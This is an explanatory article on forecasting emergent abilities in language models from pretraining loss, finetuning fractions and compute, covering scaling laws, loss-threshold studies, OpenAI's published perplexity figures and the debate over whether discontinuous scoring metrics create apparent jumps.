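# Predicting when abilities emerge in neural networks from fractions of their training data and compute

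## Emergent abilities and the task of predicting them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As developers build larger models and train them on more text, these predictions improve at a steady rate that engineers can forecast. Particular skills often don't improve this steadily. On a task such as adding three-digit numbers, small models and models several times larger both score no better than random guessing, and scores begin to rise only after some further amount of training. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Emergence prediction is the attempt to forecast where scores will start to rise while every available model still performs at chance. In one method, researchers give existing models extra training on growing shares of a task's examples and measure how this shifts the point where scores start to rise. In other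 methods, they extrapolate from models trained with a small fraction of the eventual computing power.

### How developers train and test a language model

Building a model begins with pretraining. Developers feed a very large body of text, split into pieces called tokens, through the network. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network so that the actual next token would get a higher probability. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, "unscrambling" might become "un", "scram" and "bling". *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

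The pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and the loss is the mean of these errors over a large sample of text. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. A model with a loss of 2.0 nats gives the right token a probability of about 13.5% (as a geometric mean), and a model with a loss of 1.9 nats gives it about 15%. Much of the work on emergence depends on differences in loss of about a tenth of a nat.

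Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a series of eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb of six FLOPs per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOPs. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which required roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOPs.

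Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, partway through training. An early checkpoint serves as a weaker model that requires no extra training. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model in the openly published OpenLLaMA family has checkpoints at several points up to 1 trillion training tokens, including 42 billion and 210 billion. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the central study of emergence prediction, is based on OpenLLaMA checkpoints.

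Few-shot testing measures whether a model can do a task by putting worked examples in the prompt before the real question, without changing the model's weights. To test addition, the prompt might include "What is 48 plus 76?" with the answer 124, some more solved sums, and then an unsolved one. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples. Finetuning changes the weights by continuing training on examples of one task, usually thousands or more, so a model finetuned on solved sums becomes specialised for sums. Researchers who predict emergence usually try to predict the few-shot score, and they use finetuning as a source of evidence about it.

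### The smooth fall of the loss

Forecasting the loss itself is a comparatively settled business. Over a wide range of sizes it follows a power law, which in its simple form reads

L(N) = A/N^a + E

Here L(N) is the pretraining loss of a model with N parameters, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model grew. A scales the gap between L(N) and E, and the exponent a sets how quickly that gap shrinks as N increases. Plotting L(N) − E against N on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −a.

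The exponent is small, so progress is dear. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted the law without a floor, found a ≈ 0.076, which means that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. At that rate it takes about thirteen doublings to halve it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added the floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, along with a second term for the amount of training text:

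L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and by training it on finite data. When models all train on the same amount of text, the data term is constant, and adding it to E gives back the simple form. Snell and colleagues did this for Meta's Llama 2 models, which all trained on two trillion tokens. Their losses are 1.75 nats at 7 billion parameters, 1.675 at 13 billion, 1.575 at 34 billion and 1.5 at 70 billion, a drop of 0.25 nats for ten times the parameters.

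Loss follows a curve of the same shape when compute replaces parameters. OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the floor, to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this fit, made shortly after the training run began, predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. These laws summarize measurements and hold only over a limited range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models whose slope can differ between regimes, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts less accurately as the compute gap to the larger model widens.

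### Abilities that appear late

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On few-shot tasks, this means that the score stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random. A random score is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero on sums that need an exact answer.

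One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The accuracy of GPT-3 models stays near zero across several orders of magnitude of compute and starts to rise at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, with 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, it starts to rise at 10^23 FLOPs, with 68 billion parameters. The skill is only beginning to appear at that point. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition alone is under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

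The fivefold difference in compute between GPT-3 and LaMDA also shows that the threshold does not depend on the task alone. Wei and colleagues say this explicitly, noting that better training data, for instance, might make an ability emerge in a smaller model. A forecast therefore has to be for a particular task and a particular line of models.

A skill can improve abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, because the loss is an average over all the text and any one task is a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which is harder to predict day by day than as a seasonal average. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a model went from failing at arithmetic to doing it competently, and its loss on each of those tokens fell by two nats, its overall loss would fall by 0.00002 nats, too little to notice on a loss curve.

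Wei and colleagues' definition remains in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, along with the objection that all-or-nothing scoring produces the apparent jumps. Wei and colleagues infer from the definition that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating the scores of smaller models, and some readers make that inference part of the definition. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), for example, counts abilities as emergent only if their improvement defies such extrapolation. This rules out predicting an emergent ability by extending the curve of few-shot scores, but not by every method. If it ruled out every method, any successful prediction would show that the ability had never been emergent. The definition leaves open whether some other measurement on the same small models contains the information missing from their few-shot scores.

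### The prediction problem

Snell and colleagues defined the task of predicting emergence. The emergence point is the level of training at which a model's score first rises above chance. Models that still score at or near chance are called pre-emergence models, and those past the emergence point are called post-emergence models. The forecaster has to predict the emergence point from pre-emergence models alone, and ideally give a range of uncertainty.

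The forecast is a pretraining loss, in nats, rather than a number of parameters or FLOPs. If scores are forecast to rise above chance at a loss L*, one can solve the smooth law for the model size that reaches it, N = (A/(L* − E))^(1/a), and then estimate the cost of training. Predicting which loss corresponds to which ability is harder.

Predicting when an ability will emerge is hard because flat scores contain little information about when they will start to rise. When scores are already rising, each new model adds information about the slope, and the forecaster extends the trend. But if three models with losses of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 nats all score 25% on a four-option test, the results fit a climb that starts at 1.95 nats, one that starts at 1.6, or no climb at all. Adding more models that score at chance rules out only the thresholds they have already passed. Searching for a faint early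 rise doesn't help much either, because test scores are noisy. On one reasoning test of 1,500 questions, Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, which is enough to hide a real gain of one point.

Scores that stay at chance as models grow can mislead, as happened with the Word in Context test. The test presents two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design, which reads text in only one direction, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both. Wei and colleagues recount that PaLM, a later Google model that also reads in one direction, rose above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, so more scale was enough. No one could have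 determined from the GPT-3 scores alone whether the design or the scale was at fault.

Abilities are harder to predict far in advance when the smaller models still perform at chance. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its compute, on tasks where the smaller models were already improving. Snell and colleagues, working from models at chance, predicted emergence across about a fourfold increase in compute at best, and they say that high-stakes uses may need much more. Their method relies on the finding that finetuning shifts the point of emergence to weaker models, by an amount that depends on the number of finetuning examples. They fit a formula, the emergence law, to this trend and extrapolate it to the few-shot case.

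Developers want such forecasts when they choose pretraining data or a model design, because otherwise they may have to train a large model to see any effect on the ability they care about. Safety planners and governments want time to prepare for dangerous abilities, which Snell and colleagues say include deception and writing malicious software. Ganguli and colleagues warn that a harmful ability may be absent from every small model a developer has tested.

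### Fractions of what?

Much of this literature reports results in fractions, and the same "1/8" can refer to quite different things.

A finetuning fraction is the share of a task's available examples used for finetuning. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, Snell and colleagues finetuned the same pretrained model separately on the full training set, half of it, a quarter, and so on down to 1/32. A smaller fraction gives the model less training on the task, so it behaves more like a model that has only a few examples in its prompt.

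A compute fraction is the training compute of the model or models used to make a prediction, divided by that of the model or models whose ability is being predicted. It ranged from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 for the GPT-4 forecasts, and predicting an ability in a model trained with four times as much compute gives a fraction of 1/4. A smaller fraction means the prediction extrapolates further. An experiment can involve both a data fraction and a compute fraction. For example, researchers might finetune an early checkpoint on an eighth of a task's examples to predict the ability of a model that will use four times as much training compute.

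The training fraction is used in much smaller experiments, on tasks where every possible question can be listed. One such task is addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, so that 90 + 10 gives 3. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 sums. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on a random share of tables like this one and tested them on the remainder. At a training fraction of one half, the network sees about 4,700 of the sums and has to fill in the others. The question in this setting is how large a share of the table a network needs before it can work out the rest. There is no pretraining and no larger model to forecast.

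## Pretraining loss as the scale for locating emergence

A forecaster could state an emergence point in parameters, FLOPs or nats of pretraining loss. Parameters are a poor scale because ability also depends on the amount and quality of the training text. Meta's LLaMA-13B has 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, yet it can outscore GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, college and professional subjects. Du, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to more training tokens and better filtering of the text in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). LLaMA-13B also used less compute than GPT-3, so the example is evidence against using FLOPs too. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the same compute budget can produce different losses, depending on how developers split it between a larger model and more text.

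The loss reflects all of this because it measures what a model has learned rather than what went into it. It also gives forecasters more points on the scale, since the checkpoints of a single training run have different losses but the same number of parameters. Snell and colleagues chose loss because earlier work had found that it predicts task scores well.

It isn't obvious that the loss should settle a test score. The probability that a model gives the answer y to a question x is

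p(y|x) = exp(−ℓ(y|x))

where ℓ(y|x) is the model's loss on that one answer. As Du and colleagues point out, this is not the pretraining loss, which averages over documents that a model predicts unequally well. If the training text contained nothing like the question, the model also has to generalise, and its success may depend on other things, such as its size. Two models with the same average could in principle have learned different things, one more chemistry and the other more football. Only experiments can show whether they do.

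### Models of different sizes at equal loss

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same design. The main experiment used models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and gave the checkpoints twelve tests, six in each language, by prompting them without finetuning. The tests covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense, identifying what pronouns refer to, examinations and mathematical word problems.

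On each test, the checkpoints of all three model sizes fell on a single curve of score against loss. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a rise in score. At a loss of around 2.0, only the colour of the points distinguished the model sizes in the plot.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run differ slightly from finished models, because developers make smaller adjustments to a model as its run nears the end. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These models largely fell on the same curves as one another, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

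On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K mathematics problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The threshold was the same for all three model sizes. None of the 28 smaller models scored much above chance on any of the four.

Du and colleagues found it surprising that four different tests share a threshold, though it is a little less surprising given that the four are two kinds of test, each in two languages. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the threshold, since performance on RACE, a reading test with a format much like MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues guess that the explanation is difficulty. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires the model to rely on what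 it learned in training.

Du and colleagues also checked whether right-or-wrong scoring had created the threshold by computing two continuous scores for MMLU and C-Eval. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, left chance level at the same threshold as accuracy. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, at losses above 2.2, but got no better than 0.75, which is the score of a model that gives each of four options 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). The models were learning to spread their probability more evenly without getting better at finding the answer. Du and colleagues report this check for the two exams but not for the mathematics problems, which are scored on an exact final answer.

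From these results they proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The score above chance is zero while the loss L is at or above a threshold η, and rises along some curve f(L) as L falls below η. For models trained on the same amount of text, the power law converts a loss threshold into a size threshold, so the size thresholds that Wei and colleagues observed are a special case.

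Du and colleagues also examined Meta's LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, by reading losses and scores on six tests of question answering and common sense off published charts. Most points fell on one trend. The exception was the first tenth of the 65-billion-parameter model's training, when it scored worse than smaller models at the same loss, which they suspect is because Meta had smoothed the curves. The comparison supports the rule that equal loss means equal score, but it doesn't test the threshold because the six tests include no examinations or mathematics.

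Xia and colleagues had reported a similar rule in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), which studies models throughout training, not only at the end. They found that perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, strongly predicts how well a model learns a task from its prompt. Du and colleagues object that this evidence comes only from Meta's OPT models and part of the BIG-Bench test collection. The two groups also disagree about thresholds, since Xia and colleagues favor the view that emergence comes from discontinuous scoring.

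Predicting emergence from pretraining loss requires the relationship between loss and performance to hold across model sizes, both before and after finetuning. Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA checkpoints with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using MMLU and GSM8K. At equal loss, the three sizes had similar few-shot scores, and finetuning shifted the emergence point consistently across them. They could therefore fit their emergence law to checkpoints from a single 3-billion-parameter run and treat it as holding for the whole model family.

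The rule probably doesn't extend far beyond one family of models. Du and colleagues cite work by Tay and colleagues in which models of different designs had the same pretraining loss but different scores after finetuning. They did not vary the architecture or the training algorithm in their own experiments. They also see no guarantee that larger models will reach new thresholds.

### OpenAI's losses and the abilities that came with them

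Loss as a measure of ability became a subject of public debate in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's own models for the first time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure so that safety standards could refer to it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the published figures, which are logarithms of perplexity, are losses in nats. A loss of 0.99 nats is a perplexity of about 2.7, which means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

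*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured how well 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5 predict the same held-out text from its own codebase. Base models have finished pretraining and had no further training. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, lists the main figures and the abilities that Pachocki connects with them. The probabilities in the table follow from the losses.

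| Model | Log-perplexity (nats) | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
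| Expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further major abilities, not named |

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports the same fall, from about 0.99 to under 0.8, and the same order of abilities. The step at 0.76 seems to have been abrupt. According to KIberblick's account of the post, soon after OpenAI switched to the new model, solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a single thread of its internal chat.

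GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only 0.08 nats apart on this scale, so a forecast with an error of 0.1 nats could not distinguish their abilities. The remaining distance to the unknown floor, which Pachocki names as a weakness of the measure, also matters because equal drops in nats could represent very different amounts of learning. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would close 44% of the remaining gap if no model could get below 0.6 nats on this text, but only 15% if the floor were 0.3.

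### Matching abilities to losses, and predicting them

Pachocki matched the abilities to losses, down to a loss of 0.76, only after OpenAI had trained each model and its staff had seen what it could do. Any series of improving models would yield some such list, so the list alone is weak evidence that anyone can forecast abilities from loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, made this point: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

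Du and colleagues also found their loss threshold of 2.2 retrospectively, by looking at models on both sides of it. It would become a forecast if someone used it to predict, before a new model of the same kind reached 2.2, that its MMLU score was about to rise. Snell and colleagues came closer to forecasting because they estimated emergence points from pre-emergence models alone, although they chose tests on which stronger models had already succeeded so that they could check their estimates.

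The expectation for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is made in advance, but it doesn't specify a task. According to KIberblick, Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear there and thinks nobody may be testing for them today. The expectation would count as correct if models at a loss of 0.69 did anything new and important. A prediction of emergence in Snell and colleagues' sense specifies a test and the loss at which scores on it will rise above chance, so it can turn out to be wrong.

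Predicting when loss will reach the window requires knowing how fast it will fall. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a bend in February 2026. Going from 0.76 to the window of 0.68 to 0.70 takes about five to six months at the faster rate and roughly three years at the slower one. Such a bend would change the date at which an ability is forecast to emerge, but not the loss at which it is forecast to emerge.

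### Which losses can be compared

Du and colleagues' loss of 2.2 nats can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 0.91. Du and colleagues measured loss on mixed English and Chinese text, while OpenAI measured it on computer code, which is easier to predict because so much of it repeats names and fixed phrases. Even on identical text, the loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-character passage is 500 nats. The loss is 2.0 nats per token if the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, and 2.5 if it splits it into 200. Dividing by characters gives 0.5 nats per character in both cases, so researchers use this kind of normalisation to compare models with different tokenizers.

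Mowshowitz raises this problem for OpenAI's own series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, GPT-4o used a newer one, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, later models would look worse than they are, and the tokenizer change would explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

The choice of test text can mislead in other ways. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement, because recent models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, provides some evidence against Ord's worry. Ivanov measured 19 models on web text,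 code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, but losses on single datasets agreed less consistently, so a broad mixture is safer than one narrow source.

Loss therefore works best as a scale within one series of models that share a tokenizer and training text. To compare different series, Du and colleagues suggest testing all the models on a public text and correcting for vocabulary size. C4, a large public collection of web pages, could serve as that text. Using one text ensures that researchers measure the same thing for every model, but the models will still have learned different things from their training. A model whose training text resembles C4 will have a low loss there without being better at arithmetic. Du and colleagues cite a similar result by Shin and colleagues, who found that when the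 pretraining text changes, a model with lower perplexity is not always better at learning from its prompt.

Some reductions in loss also leave a model's answers unchanged. If a model raises the probability of a correct token from 60% to 90%, its loss on that token falls from 0.51 nats to 0.11, although the token was already its first choice. Conversely, a model with a very high loss could still be very capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text a probability of zero.

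### Changes in ability at a fixed loss

After pretraining, developers now train a model further before releasing it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This post-training can change what the model does without changing its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly argues that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

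Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a general measure, from the model's release date and the loss of its base model, corrected for the tokenizer. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so the rise at a fixed loss is 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

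So roughly half of the pace of improvement did not show in the loss. Ivanov attributes this mainly to post-training, but the formula can't separate causes because its release-date term absorbs anything that improved over time without lowering the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate carries over to the strongest closed models, especially if a limit on loss led developers to put all their effort into post-training. Restricting the analysis to models from one developer changed the result more than other checks did, though the result stayed within the error bars. The index is an average over many tests, so a forecaster can't use the 52% to work out how far the emergence point of any one ability has moved.

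Loss thresholds may rise as post-training improves, because a weaker base model, which has a higher loss, may become able to do the same task. A threshold from 2025 could then be too low by 2026, and a safety planner who relied on it would expect a dangerous ability too late. Forecasts about released systems therefore need to state what post-training they assume.

Loss has also moved faster than measured ability. OpenAI's loss bent sharply downward in 2026, while two capability indices kept to their earlier trends. To explain the gap, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, which could change the relation between loss and measured ability, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis,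 and its note had less review than its usual reports.

Most defenders of loss as a measure accept that it omits post-training. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of the proposal but argues that the alternatives are worse, because models soon reach the top of any particular test, while perplexity has remained the same measure for years. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR staff member who thinks loss is a much better basis than compute for pacing AI development, because much recent progress comes from getting more out of each operation. Mowshowitz responds to the objection that companies measure loss on different text by saying that comparisons within one company's models are enough to begin with.

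In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) defends the measure on different grounds, arguing that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it, so the loss describes the foundation for later gains. Raschka acknowledges that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds that it still tracks how good models seem in real use. This impression is weaker evidence than Du and colleagues' curves.

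Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees drawbacks in basing a limit on AI development on loss, but calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Predicting few-shot emergence only requires loss as a research tool, because Snell and colleagues test base models that have had no reinforcement learning.

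## How the choice of score hides or reveals progress before emergence

A plot of emergence shows a test score against a measure of training, such as pretraining loss. The most common scores give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Exact match gives 1 if the model's output is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise, however narrow the margin. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scores like these can produce a sudden jump even when the models improve steadily.

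### Steady progress that looks like a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all ten, so the expected score is p^10.

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
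| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right independently with probability p, and exact match gives credit only when all ten are right. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of errors per answer from 5 to 2 but raises exact match by only 11 percentage points. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts errors by just 1.5 but raises exact match by 49 points. On a test of 500 questions, a model with p = 0.5 would probably get none right, so it would score the same as a model with no ability.

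Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo put this in general form. They assume that the loss per token follows a power law (N/c)^α in the number of parameters N, with α negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and for an answer of L tokens

exact match ≈ exp(−(N/c)^α)^L

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" proposes a more gradual score, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the output. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, this is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. The paper concedes that a model's errors on neighbouring tokens aren't really independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones. Small test sets make the improvement look more sudden, since the lowest nonzero score on 100 questions is 1%. A shortage of large models does too,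 because it leaves a gap in the curve where it climbs.

The researchers tested this on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. As the models got larger, exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits jumped, while token edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. The researchers then generated extra test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, was above chance on exact match, with accuracy falling roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This second result is more useful to forecasters because it keeps the original score and shows that the apparent zeros were small positive numbers. However, four is a small number of models for judging whether a curve is smooth.

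"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveyed BIG-Bench, which has at least 220 tasks and 39 different scores. At most five of the scores showed signs of emergence, by a measure that compares the total change in score with the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two scores, since widely used scores will also turn up in most reports of emergence. But BIG-Bench often applies several scores to one task, and the jumps rarely appeared under the others. For the LaMDA models, replacing multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score made the jumps disappear. Some jumps may also be luck. With 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families, there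 are some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million), and a few will show a jump by chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the same results looked like a sudden new ability. This proves that the choice of score can create a jump, but it doesn't establish the cause of any particular jump in a language model. The researchers do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be products of the analysis.

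### Jumps that survive a change of score

Snell and colleagues reply that the score people care about may be discontinuous by nature. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a policymaker worried about malicious software wants to know when the programs will work. Changing the score also doesn't always remove the jump. Snell and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score based on the model's log-probabilities on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On both tests, the curve was still flat before an elbow, the point where it begins to rise. Du and colleagues had found the same on MMLU when they scored the probability of the correct option.

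A continuous score can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the ability. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Wu and Lo looked at a BIG-Bench task of unscrambling words. Exact match stays near zero and then rises sharply, while token edit distance improves among the weakest models and then levels off. The two scores correlate poorly, so forecasting edit distance would be of little help in predicting when models will start to find the word.

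*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate over emergence, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps in performance but not others. The jumps that remain include cases where repeated training runs of the same model split into a group that learns the skill and a group that doesn't.

One way to predict emergence is to extrapolate a smooth score and convert the result into accuracy. This requires a score that both improves before the elbow and converts reliably into accuracy. On multiple-choice tests these two requirements conflict, so prediction is harder than it would be if the metric argument held everywhere.

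### From log-probability to accuracy

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues broke the calculation of multiple-choice accuracy into steps and checked how well each intermediate quantity tracks training compute.

1. The model assigns a log-probability to the text of the correct option, in competition with everything else it could write.
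2. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability, p_vocab(correct).
3. Dividing by the total probability of the options on offer gives the correct option's share: p_choices(correct) = p_vocab(correct) / Σ p_vocab(option i).
4. Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers ran five families of open models, at many sizes and checkpoints, on twelve well-known tests. For each question, they computed the correlation between a model's training compute and its score at each step. On ARC Challenge, which contains difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability. Taking the exponential doesn't change the rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order. Normalizing against the other options left only about 40% of the questions above 0.75, and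 converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had recommended as a smooth substitute, did about as badly as p_choices, because it also depends on the other options. The same ordering of scores held in at least 82% of the combinations of test, model family and summary statistic.

Accuracy is harder to predict than p_vocab because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose the correct option has 40% of the probability. The model answers correctly if the other three options have 20% each, but wrongly if one of them has the remaining 60%. More compute can even turn a right answer into a wrong one while raising the probability of the correct option. For example, suppose a small model gives the correct option a p_vocab of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01, so the correct option wins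 with a 40% share. A larger model gives the correct option 0.10, but gives one wrong option 0.20 and the other two 0.05 each. The correct option's share falls to 25%, and accuracy on that question falls from 1 to 0.

A forecast of multiple-choice accuracy has to include the probability of each wrong option on each question, not just their average, because the model gets a question wrong if any single wrong option overtakes the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute grows, which gives some reason to think such forecasts are possible. But at any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether anyone can fit and extrapolate the trends.

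These correlations concern single questions, and scores on a whole test can be more predictable. Du and colleagues' checkpoints fell on one curve of score against loss for each test. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues answer that the shifts among wrong options don't cancel out in an average the way ordinary noise does. Both can be true, since different models may follow the same curve even if its flat part doesn't show where it will bend.

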